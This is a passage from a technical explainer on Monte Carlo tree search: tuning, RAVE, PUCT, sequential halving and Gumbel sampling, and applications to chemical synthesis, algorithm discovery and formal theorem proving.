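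A sensible first guess for c makes the bonus about as large as the sampling error. If an action wins half of its rollouts, the average of 8 rollouts has a standard error of √(0.25/8) = 0.18, and c = 0.2 gives a bonus of 0.19. A less noisy evaluation allows a smaller c. The user can then try values between about 0.05 and 1 on problems with known answers, using the number of iterations planned for the real task. The value of c also depends on how a paper writes the formula. Gelly and Silver leave out the 2 under the square root, so c = 0.2 here corresponds to 0.28 in their notation.

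Tuning does not always find a good exploration constant. *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) cites a study of battles in a strategy game where extensive tuning found no constant that worked reasonably well in all states. One simple improvement is to use two constants. In *Doing Better Than UCT* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2014), UCT did better on the sailing problem with a larger constant at the root than at the nodes below it.

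### Slow learning about each move

UCT estimates a move's value at a node only from iterations that play it there. In Go, however, a move is often worth about the same now as a few turns later. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which Gelly and Silver describe in MoGo, uses this similarity by crediting the result of a game to every move in it, as Gobble did, but it keeps separate records at each node.

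Besides the usual average Q(s, a), each node stores a second average, Q̃(s, a). This covers all iterations that passed through s and in which the same player chose a at that point or any later one, including during the rollout. A single game therefore updates dozens of moves at each node on its path. The program combines the two averages:

Q_RAVE(s, a) = (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β Q̃(s, a).

The weight β starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as direct evidence accumulates. MoGo's first schedule was β = √(k / (3N(s) + k)), which gives the two averages equal weight when the node has had k visits.

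With 3,000 iterations per move, MoGo won 24% of its games against GNU Go when it didn't use RAVE and between 50% and 60% when it did, depending on k. MoGo played 2,300 games at each setting, so the gain is far larger than chance could explain. The best values of k were 1,000 or more, which suggests that the shared average stays more reliable for a long time.

Gelly and Silver also derived a schedule from the errors of the two averages. Direct results have no bias in their model, only a variance σ². The shared average has a smaller variance σ̃² but also a bias b, because a move's value does change during the game. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combination is

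(1 − β)²σ² + β²(σ̃² + b²),

which is smallest at β = σ² / (σ² + σ̃² + b²). In an even position with results of 0 or 1, the variances are about 1/(4n) and 1/(4ñ), where n and ñ are the numbers of results in the direct and the shared average. This gives

β = ñ / (n + ñ + 4nñb²).

With b = 0.1, β is 0.69 after 10 direct results and 200 shared ones, and 0.02 after 1,000 direct and 5,000 shared. Even with unlimited shared results, the direct average has half the weight after 25 visits. This schedule raised MoGo's rating by 80 points on the 9×9 board and by more than 100 on the full board. The formula worked well even though the two errors are not really independent, since the same games contribute to both averages.

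Using a single value of b for all moves is crude. During a fight, one nearby stone, or sometimes one in the opposite corner, can make a move pointless or essential. The shared average is then inaccurate for the most important move, and MoGo may not try that move again for many iterations. RAVE is also poorly suited to problems where an action has little meaning outside the state it was chosen in. In chess, for example, a capture may be impossible one turn later.

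With RAVE, MoGo played best when the exploration constant was zero. Gelly and Silver explain that the shared averages keep changing even for moves that the program does not select, so the program has less need to explore deliberately. They tested this only with tens of thousands of iterations per move, and expected that an exploration bonus might help again with millions. Domshlak and Feldman go further, arguing that the successful programs built on UCT all relied on additions such as RAVE and that the bandit rule itself contributed little. The zero constant supports their argument, at least for MoGo.

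### More actions than the program can try

A program that has to try every action once can spend all its iterations on first visits. Progressive widening avoids this by limiting how many children a node may have. After n visits, the limit is

C · n^α,

rounded down but never less than 1, where C is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Whenever the limit rises, the program adds another action. In between, it uses its normal selection rule on the actions it already has.

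With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 4 children after 16 visits, 10 after 100 and 31 after 1,000. At 100 visits, each child has had 10 visits on average. With 200 legal moves, UCB1 would still be trying moves for the first time at that point. A larger α widens the tree faster. With α = 0.7, the limit after 100 visits is 25.

The order in which actions enter therefore matters. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the 50th action enters only when the node reaches 2,500 visits. Gelly and Silver report that a later version of Crazy Stone used 17,000 patterns from expert games to help order the moves. If a good action is low on the list, the program finds it late, whereas permanent pruning could exclude it altogether.

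When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the program cannot list them all. It can instead draw a new action at random each time the limit rises. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler approach, Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of actions and searches only among those. This keeps the tree narrow, but further search cannot find an action missing from the sample.

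### Prior knowledge about the actions

A program can often estimate which actions are good before it searches. One way to use these estimates is to treat them as results from imaginary games. For each new node in MoGo's tree, Gelly and Silver set the moves' starting values with an evaluation function and gave each value the weight of M results. The best of four functions was learned through self-play and raised the win rate against GNU Go from 60% to 69%. It worked best with M = 50 in the RAVE average. A wrong rating matters less as real results accumulate. With M = 50, a move rated at 0.8 falls to 0.6 if its next 50 results average 0.4.

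PUCT puts the knowledge in the bonus instead. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go entirely from games against itself, selects the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the iterations that took action a. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that a neural network assigned to a in that position. √N(s) grows with the number of visits to the node, so an action's bonus grows while other actions are chosen. The denominator reduces an action's bonus each time that action is visited. The 1 in the denominator gives an unvisited action a finite score, so the program does not have to try every action first. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

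Suppose a node has had 16 visits and c is 1.25.

| Action | Prior | Visits | Average | PUCT bonus | PUCT score | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.75 |

PUCT picks B, which has the best average and a moderate prior. UCB1 picks C because C has had only one visit. If all three averages were equal, PUCT would visit each action roughly in proportion to its prior.

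A low prior can also keep a good action out of the search. In AlphaZero, an unvisited action has a value of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a prior of 0.01 and c = 1.25, its score is 0.0125√N(s). If the leading action keeps a score of 0.6, the program first tries the unlikely one after about 2,300 visits to the node. To counter this during training, AlphaZero mixes random numbers into the priors at the root. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses the common setting of 75% network prior and 25% noise. It also uses AlphaZero's constants, so c starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.29 after 800 visits and 1.95 after 20,000.

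AlphaGo Zero also used the same network to replace the rollout. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol evaluated a new node by averaging the result of a rollout with the estimate of a value network, a neural network trained to predict the winner. In AlphaGo Zero, when an iteration reaches a new position, the program runs the network once to get both the priors for its moves and a value. It stores the priors and backs up the value as if it were the result of a game. After each training game, the program adjusts the priors towards the visit counts from its searches and the value towards the actual result, so the next search starts from better estimates.

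A learned value is less noisy than the result of one random game, and the program doesn't have to play hundreds of moves to get it. But repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce its error, because the network returns the same value for a position every time, while a second rollout gives a new sample. Only deeper search can correct the error, by reaching positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

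### What PUCT approximates

PUCT looks like an improvised formula, but in 2020 Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Suppose that it keeps the scores of all actions near a common level L. Setting the formula equal to L and solving for the visits gives

1 + N(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (L − Q(s, a)).

Dividing by N(s) + K, where K is the number of actions, turns the left side into shares y(a) that add up to 1:

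y(a) = λ P(s, a) / (L − Q(s, a)), with λ = c√N(s) / (N(s) + K).

These are exactly the shares that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(s, a) − λ KL(P, y).

The first term is the expected value of choosing an action with probabilities y. The second penalises moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers call this kind of problem regularised policy optimisation. The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks as visits accumulate. With three actions and c = 1.25, it is 0.26 after 16 visits and 0.03 after 1,600.

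The approximation is poor when there are few visits, because visits come in whole numbers. After 16 visits, an action that should have a 3% share has either no visits or one, which is a 6% share. Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the exact shares and used them in place of visit counts, which gave better results than AlphaZero's rule in several domains.

### When only the final choice counts

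Coulom's objection to bandit rules was that only the final choice at the root matters. Simple regret, the expected loss from that choice, is

Σ Δᵢ · P(the program recommends action i),

where Δᵢ is again the gap between action i and the best one.

Keeping simple regret low conflicts with keeping total regret low. In the earlier example, two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. After 1,000 trials, UCB1 has about half the total regret of equal division because it has tried the worse option only about 250 times. But the extra trials that equal division gives the worse option make its comparison of the two more precise. If we treat the averages as normally distributed, equal division recommends the worse option about 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.3% for UCB1.

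Tolpin and Shimony compare upper bounds on simple regret. As the number of trials grows, the bound for UCB1 falls as a power of that number, with an exponent proportional to Δᵢ², while the bound for the half-and-half rule from their sailing experiments falls exponentially. In random bandit problems with 32 options, half-and-half did best with few trials and the √N version of UCB1 did best with many. The same pattern appeared in small search trees with 16 or 64 actions at the root.

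Domshlak and Feldman go further and argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for any problem of this kind. Their alternative, BRUE, separates exploring from estimating. In each iteration, it chooses actions at random down to a depth that changes between iterations, then follows the best actions known so far. It updates the average for only the last randomly chosen action, so random choices higher in the tree never lower that average. BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of iterations.

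In the sailing problem, without the accurate evaluation function used in the 2006 experiment, BRUE started slowly but overtook UCT. A modified version, BRUE_IC, was better than UCT from the beginning. BRUE_IC also came first on all five benchmarks from a 2011 planning competition, with about five seconds per decision. Plain Monte Carlo scored about as well as UCT on these benchmarks. This may reflect the benchmarks more than a weakness in UCT, because their large numbers of actions left time for only a very shallow tree. The comparison excluded priors and learned values, so it doesn't show that BRUE would beat a program that has them.

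### Sequential halving

Sequential halving is a simple way to allocate a fixed number of trials before making one final choice. It divides the trials equally among log₂ m rounds for m candidates. In each round, every remaining candidate gets the same number of trials, and the worse half then drops out. With 16 candidates and 64 trials, each of the four rounds has 16 trials.

| Round | Candidates | New trials each | Total trials each |
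|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The two finalists have had 15 trials each, whereas dividing the trials equally would give every candidate 4. In a tree search, each trial is an iteration that starts with the candidate action and then uses another rule, such as PUCT, to choose actions below the root.

If the iterations don't divide evenly, the last round can take the remainder. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) uses the method to design chemical plants. With 200 iterations and 16 candidates, each remaining candidate gets 3 iterations in the first round, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and 28 in the fourth.

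When rewards are noisy, the early rounds can eliminate the best candidate. Suppose the best of the 16 candidates wins 70% of its rollouts and the others win 50%. After one rollout each, with ties broken at random, the best candidate survives the first round only 66% of the time. Starting with four candidates would give each of them 8 rollouts before the first cut, but another method would first have to choose four that include the best one. Learned values help because one evaluation carries more information than one rollout.

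Sequential halving has no exploration constant, and Danihelka and colleagues found it easier to tune than two bandit rules designed for simple regret. However, it requires the number of trials to be set in advance, so a program that may have to stop at any moment loses part of the benefit.

### Gumbel sampling at the root

Sequential halving needs a list of candidate actions. Danihelka and colleagues show that the obvious choice, the actions with the highest priors, can make a program perform worse than its own network. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and their priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random according to the priors yields 0.2 on average, but a search limited to the two actions with the highest priors always yields 0.

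Their remedy is to draw the candidates at random, without drawing any action twice, so that every action has a chance:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for each action from the Gumbel distribution, for instance as −ln(−ln u) with u uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Add g(a) to the logarithm of the prior, and keep the m actions with the highest sums.
3. Evaluate these actions and choose the one with the highest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the action's value and σ is an increasing function.

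Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the action with the highest sum in step 2 is a random draw from the prior. If the program played that action, its expected value would equal the network's. Step 3 changes to another action only if σ(q(a)) is higher for that action, which means its value is higher too, so the expected value can't fall below the network's. The proof requires correct values and the same random numbers in both steps.

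In the example, suppose the random numbers are 0.2, −0.3 and 1.1. The sums are −0.49, −1.50 and −0.51, so the first and third actions become the candidates, and the program then chooses the third because its value is higher. Over all draws, the third action is among the two candidates 49% of the time. Two evaluations thus raise the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.49, provided σ gives the values enough weight.

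Danihelka and colleagues use σ(q) = (50 + N_max) · q for board games, where N_max is the visit count of the most-visited action. Because N_max grows during the search, the prior gradually loses influence. When there are more iterations than candidates, sequential halving distributes the iterations and ranks the candidates by the sum in step 3. The last candidate left is the action to play.

The full version also changes selection below the root. It calculates improved probabilities π′(a) proportional to P(a) · exp(σ(q(a))), using an estimate of the node's value as q(a) for unvisited actions. It then picks the action with the highest π′(a) − N(s, a)/(1 + N(s)), which keeps each action's share of visits close to π′(a) without randomness.

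The gains are largest when iterations are scarce. Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 iterations per move and tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 iterations or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned with 2. The search in those runs had too few iterations for any halving, so the improvement came from the sampling. With 400 iterations per move, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded MuZero on 19×19 Go and AlphaZero on chess.

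These experiments measure how well a network learns from small searches. Oren and colleagues tested the search itself, in 9×9 Go and chess, by giving every selection rule the same network and between 8 and 256 iterations per move. PUCT was almost always the weakest. The comparison somewhat favours the Gumbel rules, because a Gumbel program had trained the network, and they did not tune the rules separately for each number of iterations.

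The strongest version in their tests changes σ so that an action's value counts for less when the action has had few visits. UCB1 raises an action's score when its value is uncertain, whereas this rule stays closer to the prior until there is more evidence. The strongest version also uses a network that predicts a separate value for each action, so even unvisited actions have their own estimates. It beat all the other rules at every number of iterations, but without the separate action values, the new rule did not improve on the standard Gumbel search at 8 and 24 iterations. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) has since applied Gumbel sampling and sequential halving to language models.

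| Difficulty | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus outweighs the rewards | Rescale the rewards and reduce c | Test problems and a realistic number of iterations |
| Too few results for each move | RAVE | Actions whose value changes little from one state to the next |
| Too many actions to try | Progressive widening, or a sampled subset | A good order, or a good source of samples |
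| A model can rank the actions in advance | PUCT | Priors that are not close to zero for good actions |
| Rollouts are slow or noisy | A learned value | Training data, and errors that deeper search can correct |
| Only the final choice matters | Sequential halving at the root | A known number of iterations |
| Fewer iterations than actions | Gumbel sampling at the root | A prior and fairly accurate values |

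## Setting up a problem that is not a game

Using UCT outside games requires describing the problem as a series of choices with a score at the end. The sailing problem already has this form, but most problems don't. A poor description can ruin the search with any selection rule.

### Five definitions and a check

Suppose a hospital has 20 measurements for each patient and wants the five that best predict a disease. Statisticians call this feature selection. To search for the five with UCT, we need to define:

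1. The state, which must contain everything that affects later choices and the reward. Here it is the set of measurements chosen so far.
2. The legal actions. The program can add any measurement that is not yet in the set.
3. The end, which comes when the set has five members. A problem with no natural end needs a limit on the number of steps.
4. The reward and its range. The program trains a model on the five measurements, and the reward is the share of other patients that the model classifies correctly. If nearly all sets score between 0.70 and 0.85, the program should rescale the rewards.
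5. The simulator. Adding a measurement to a set takes no time, but calculating the reward requires a full training run.

Whether a problem needs a tree search depends partly on how long each simulation takes. There are only 15,504 ways to choose 5 measurements from 20. If training on each set takes two seconds, a computer can try them all in under nine hours. Choosing 10 from 100 gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets, which is far too many to try.

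The next check is whether samples can distinguish a good early choice from a bad one. Suppose two measurements are useless alone but raise accuracy by 0.10 together. If the program starts with one of them and picks the other four at random, it includes the partner 21% of the time. If it starts with an unrelated measurement, it includes both only 3.5% of the time. The average reward for the two starting choices therefore differs by about 0.018. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 across rollouts, 100 rollouts per first choice are enough to detect this difference, because it is about four times its standard error.

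If the gain requires three particular measurements, the difference falls to 0.003, less than one standard error, so the search has almost nothing to guide it towards the first of the three.

A user can run this check before building a tree by comparing the average rollout rewards of a few first actions. It is also worth checking that the averages rank first actions correctly on a small version of the problem with a known solution, because averages can be misleading, as in a chess trap. If the check fails, the user can reward partial success or make the rollouts less random.

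### Searching without an opponent

A program solving a puzzle can play any good sequence it has found, whereas in a two-player game the opponent may be able to prevent it. Suppose every rollout after action A scores 60, while rollouts after action B score 100 one time in ten and 20 otherwise. B's average is only 28, but the program should choose B and repeat the sequence that scored 100.

Schadd, Winands and colleagues adapted UCT to such problems in *Single-Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2008). They tested it on SameGame, a puzzle on a 15 × 15 board filled with blocks of five colours. A move removes a group of n touching blocks of one colour and earns (n − 2)² points, and clearing the board earns another 1,000. A game played at random lasts about 64 moves with about 21 options at each, so there are roughly 10⁸⁵ possible games.

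Their program picks the move with the highest

X̄ + C √(ln N / n) + √((Σx² − nX̄² + D) / n),

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, x stands for each score that followed it, and X̄ is their average. The first two terms are UCT. Under the last square root is the variance of the move's scores, plus D/n for moves with few trials. Suppose two moves have both averaged 2,500 points over 100 games, with standard deviations of 100 and 600. With D = 10,000, the last term adds about 100 points to the first move and 600 to the second. An ordinary exploration bonus shrinks towards zero, but this term stays large for as long as the results vary.

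Schadd and colleagues used values of C between 0.1 and 1. Since SameGame scores run into the thousands, the UCB1 term adds at most a few points, and nearly all of the exploration bonus comes from D and the variance. With 100,000 nodes, the setting with the least exploration did best, averaging 2,552 points against 2,197 for the setting with the most. With five million nodes, the middle setting did best, at 3,008. Schadd and colleagues did not report a run without the variance term, so its contribution is unknown.

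Improving the rollouts helped more than changing any of these settings. Purely random rollouts gave an average of 2,069 points. Rollouts that avoided the most common colour, so that its blocks could merge into large groups, gave an average of 3,038.

Schadd and colleagues also tried backing up values other than the average, but the average gave the best results. The program records the best score separately. It doesn't have to stop and play a move, as it would in a game, so it can spend its whole budget on one search from the starting position and then output a complete solution.

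However, a single search can get stuck on a fairly good line of play. Running ten searches of 50,000 nodes each and keeping the best result gave an average of 2,970 points, close to what one search achieved with five million nodes. Splitting the same total budget among more than ten searches made the trees too shallow, and scores fell. On a standard set of 20 puzzles, 1,000 short searches per puzzle scored 73,998 points in total, only 1.6% more than the best earlier program's 72,816. The earlier program still scored higher on nine of the puzzles.

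Keeping the best result is safe only if the program can reproduce it. When chance affects the outcome, a user may also want to avoid variable results. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* does this by replacing the average cost with (1/β) ln E[exp(βx)], where x is the cost. Suppose one action always costs 0.5 and another costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but with β = 5 the formula gives 0.5 for the first and 0.86 for the second, so the search prefers the first.

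### Different routes to the same state

The order in which the hospital picks its measurements makes no difference, but a plain tree stores each order separately. Five measurements can be picked in 120 orders, so the 15,504 sets become about 1.9 million leaves.

All action sequences that reach the same set can share one node. The program looks up each new state in a table and links to the existing node if there is one. It should keep visit counts for each action as well as each node, because a shared node also receives visits from other parents. If actions can undo each other, the program must also prevent loops.

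Changing the actions is sometimes an easier way to remove the duplicates. The program could go through the 20 measurements in a fixed order and decide whether to include each one. Exactly one sequence of decisions then leads to each set, but the tree is 20 levels deep instead of five, and the program can't include a useful measurement late in the list until it has decided on all the earlier ones.

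### Planning a chemical synthesis

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They look for a reaction that would produce it from simpler molecules, then do the same for those, until they reach substances they can buy. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017), a preprint of their 2018 *Nature* article, applies MCTS to this search.

A state is the set of molecules that the chemist still needs. At the root, the set contains only the target. An action applies a known type of reaction in reverse to one of the molecules and replaces it with its ingredients. The search succeeds when every molecule in the set belongs to a list of 423,731 building blocks, and fails if no action is available or the route gets too long.

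The program cannot look up whether a reaction will work on a new molecule, and finding out would take a laboratory experiment or a slow quantum-chemical calculation. Segler and colleagues therefore built the simulator from 12.4 million published reactions. They used a program to extract 301,671 general rules from these reactions, of which about 46,000 match a typical molecule.

A neural network ranks the rules by how likely chemists are to use them. On reactions published after its training data, the rule the chemists had used came first in 31% of cases and was among the top 50 in 72.5%. The search considers only those 50. A second network then removes reactions it predicts will fail. Since journals rarely publish failed reactions, Segler and colleagues generated 100 million presumed failures to train it, for example by applying rules to known ingredients and treating any product other than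 the reported one as wrong.

The search uses a form of PUCT, with the first network's probabilities as priors. Rollouts use a smaller network that takes 10 milliseconds per prediction instead of 90. The reward is 1 if the rollout reduces everything to building blocks, a fraction if it succeeds for only some of the molecules, and −1 if it fails. A state already solved within the tree earns 10. The program then multiplies the reward by

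(25 − L + 0.99 Σ P) / 25,

or by zero if this is negative, where L is the number of steps and ΣP adds up their priors. This favours short routes made of familiar reactions. The factor is 0.88 for six steps with priors of 0.5, 0.97 for six steps with priors of 0.9, and 0.76 for twelve steps with priors of 0.5.

Rollouts are useful here because nobody has a good formula for how hard a molecule is to make. Chemists disagree about it, and a complicated molecule may take only a few steps if the right building block is for sale.

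The test used 497 molecules first reported after 2014, while the networks had learned only from earlier reactions. Best-first search, the main alternative, always extends the route with the lowest estimated cost. Segler and colleagues ran two versions of it, one with costs from the neural network and one with costs from a hand-written formula. With five seconds per molecule, MCTS solved over 80% of the molecules, the neural version solved 40%, and the hand-written version solved none. The table shows the results with up to three runs of five minutes.

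| Search | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS with priors in the selection rule | 95.2% | 13 s |
| Random sampling from the network, no tree | 89.5% | 276 s |
| UCT among the network's suggestions, no priors | 87.1% | 30 s |
| Best-first search, neural costs | 84.2% | 39 s |
| Best-first search, hand-written costs | 55.5% | 422 s |

(The preprint's text gives 45.6% for the last row.) Most of the success comes from the network that proposes reactions, since sampling from it without a tree solved nearly 90% of the molecules. Adding the tree made the search about 20 times faster and found routes for another 6%.

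"Solved" means only that the program found a route that is valid under its own model. To judge the routes' quality, Segler and colleagues asked 45 graduate-level chemists in Germany and China to choose between the program's route and a published route to the same molecule, without knowing which was which. The chemists chose the program's route in 57% of 128 comparisons covering nine molecules, which was not significantly more than half. Nine molecules are too few to establish that the routes are equally good, and nobody tested the program's routes in a laboratory.

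In a second test, chemists preferred the MCTS routes to those of the hand-written search by 68% to 32%. The hand-written search also lacked the ranking network and the filter, so this result is weak evidence about tree search itself. Segler and colleagues add that the program could not handle natural products, which are often large and behave unpredictably.

Later planners kept this formulation but changed the search. *Retrosynthetic planning with experience-guided Monte Carlo tree search* (Hong, Zhuo and colleagues, 2021) replaced the rollout with a network that learns from earlier searches. The open-source planner AiZynthFinder also uses MCTS, while Retro* (2020) uses a best-first search with learned costs.

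### Discovering algorithms

Programs descended from AlphaZero have found faster algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. In both cases, the difficult part was turning the search for an algorithm into a series of small steps.

The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for a shorter method as a game. The state is a three-dimensional table that records which products of entries are still missing from the answer. An action adds one multiplication to the algorithm and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when the table contains only zeros. Each step lowers the score by one point, so the shortest algorithm gets the highest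 score. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications.

Even in that arithmetic, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible actions at every step, so AlphaTensor needs a network to propose a small sample of them. A finished algorithm is easy to check by adding up the contributions and comparing the sum with the original table.

AlphaDev (2023) writes sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its state is the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. The reward depends on correctness and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers uses 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five numbers uses 42 instead of 46.

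AlphaEvolve (2025), DeepMind's best-known later system for this kind of problem, uses evolutionary search instead of MCTS. Language models rewrite whole programs, and the search keeps the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where AlphaTensor had not improved on 49.

### Formal proofs and subgoals

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof state lists what is known and what remains to be proved. An action is a tactic, a short command such as "use induction on n". Lean either carries it out or rejects it, and the result is exact, unlike the chemistry simulator's. The search ends when nothing remains to be proved.

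There are infinitely many possible tactics, because a tactic is text that can contain any formula. A language model therefore proposes a few tactics for each state, and the program discards those that Lean rejects.

A tactic can also split one goal into several. Induction, for instance, creates a base case and an induction step, and the proof needs both. Search programs handle this with OR nodes, which are solved if any one of their actions succeeds, and AND nodes, which are solved only when all their children are.

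Averaging the subgoals' values gives the wrong result at an AND node, where every subgoal must be proved. Suppose one subgoal has a 90% chance of being provable and the other has a 20% chance. Their average is 55%, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are provable is only 18%. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) therefore multiplies the subgoals' values. In each iteration, its search follows all the subgoals of each tactic it chooses, so it selects a branching proof attempt rather than a single path.

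DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe, uses the number of steps instead. Each tactic subtracts one point, and an AND node takes the value of its hardest child. If the subgoals need three and eight more steps, the node's value is −8. This rewards tactics that split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. At an AND node, the search also favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since work on the easy one is wasted if the hard one is impossible.

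Synthesis planning has the same structure, since the chemist needs every ingredient. Segler and colleagues avoided AND nodes by keeping all the molecules in one state. This approach is simpler, but the program may solve the same molecule again in many states. In Lean, a program cannot always separate the subgoals, because two of them may share an unknown value that has to be the same in both.

Lample and colleagues tested their search on theorems in Metamath, another proof language. With a model trained only on human proofs, their system proved 65.4% of a held-out set, while OpenAI's earlier prover GPT-f proved 56.5%. The two systems also used different models, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Further training on the system's own proofs raised its score on a separate test set from 61.2% to 72.4%.

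AlphaProof learned from about 80 million formal problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of computation on each. The table shows how much extra computing helped on past IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors.

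| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training on variants of the problem, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about 11% more of the problems when it searched for 360 times as long. For the hardest ones, it had to keep learning by practising on variants of each problem, which a language model had written.

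### Proof search in 2026

Some new provers still use MCTS. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a small open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The search discards any tactic that leads back to a state already on the current path, and merges tactics that lead to the same result. The prover solved 195 of 244 high-school competition problems, with up to 32 attempts at each.

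The search contributed little to that score. With 512 iterations per attempt instead of 8,192, the prover still solved 188 problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the learned values with zero, it solved 193, although its proofs were slightly longer. They also list two provers that write whole proofs at once and score 84.6% and 86.1%, compared with 79.9% for theirs. Those models are several times larger, and the comparison does not control for the amount of computing used.

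The strongest recent results come from general language models that write a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models such a loop with no search tree. GPT-5.5 in this loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems. *Eureka* (2026) reports the same number with an open-weight model that had no special training for the task.

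AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research problems with known solutions. Moalla and colleagues matched this with an open-weight model at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem, and solved 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is not a fair test of tree search, because AlphaProof's network is much older and has only 3 billion parameters, but it does show that a strong model can solve such problems without tree search.

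Tree search can also be one tool among several. In AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's 2026 system, language models write proof outlines with gaps, and an evolutionary search improves them. The models can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, as *OEIS Open* (2026) explains. AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open Erdős problems. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Moalla and colleagues ran their more efficient loop on five open Erdős problems with the same language model. It did at least as well as the full Nexus system and cost no more.

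Some of these systems keep the AND–OR structure but drop the bandit rule. *LEAP* (2026) stores a proof as a graph of goals and subgoals. Lean checks that the subgoals would together prove the goal, and a language model judges whether they are easier than the goal. Without that judgment, the program can keep splitting a problem into parts that are just as hard. Tree search may still be useful with weaker models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a simple loop with GPT-5.4 solved 95% of a set of program-checking tasks, so the thesis proposes tree search mainly for smaller models.

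### What the successful cases share

| Problem | Actions considered in a state | Simulator | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SameGame | All legal moves, about 21 | Rules of the puzzle | Exact score |
| Chemical synthesis | At most 50 reactions | Learned from published reactions | Learned filter, then a laboratory |
| Matrix multiplication | A sample from a network | Exact arithmetic | Exact |
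| Formal proof | A few tactics from a language model | Lean | Lean |

In each case the search chooses from a short, finite list, even where the full set of actions is enormous or infinite. A model's list can leave out good actions. In chemical synthesis, the reaction that chemists had used was missing from the model's top 50 more than a quarter of the time, although another route often exists.

Simulation is also fast enough to repeat thousands of times. Segler and colleagues had to replace real chemistry with a fast approximation for this. The hospital could similarly train a simpler model during the search and a full one only for the best few sets.

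The most important feature is a reliable test of the finished result, because a search that tries thousands of candidates will also find those that pass only because of errors in the test. The hospital should check its chosen five measurements on patients whose data were not used in the search. Even Lean guarantees only that a proof proves the formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Moalla and colleagues' program "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because its Lean translation left out a condition.

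## Choosing states and actions when the moves are text

In the Lean provers, a language model suggests tactics and Lean computes the effect of each one. Most tasks in ordinary language have neither an exact simulator nor a list of legal moves, so the designer first has to decide what counts as a move.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on all the text so far. To write an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

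### Four sizes of action

The state is the task together with everything written so far, and an action adds more text. The smallest possible action is a single token. A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens and an answer can be a thousand tokens long, so the tree is very wide and deep. The model provides an exact prior for every token without extra computation, but most tokens have little effect on the outcome, and a score for half a sentence is not very informative.

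A reasoning step, such as a sentence or a line of calculation, is long enough for another model to judge and short enough that the program can discard a mistake without losing the good work before it. The possible steps are too many to list, so the program samples a few from the language model.

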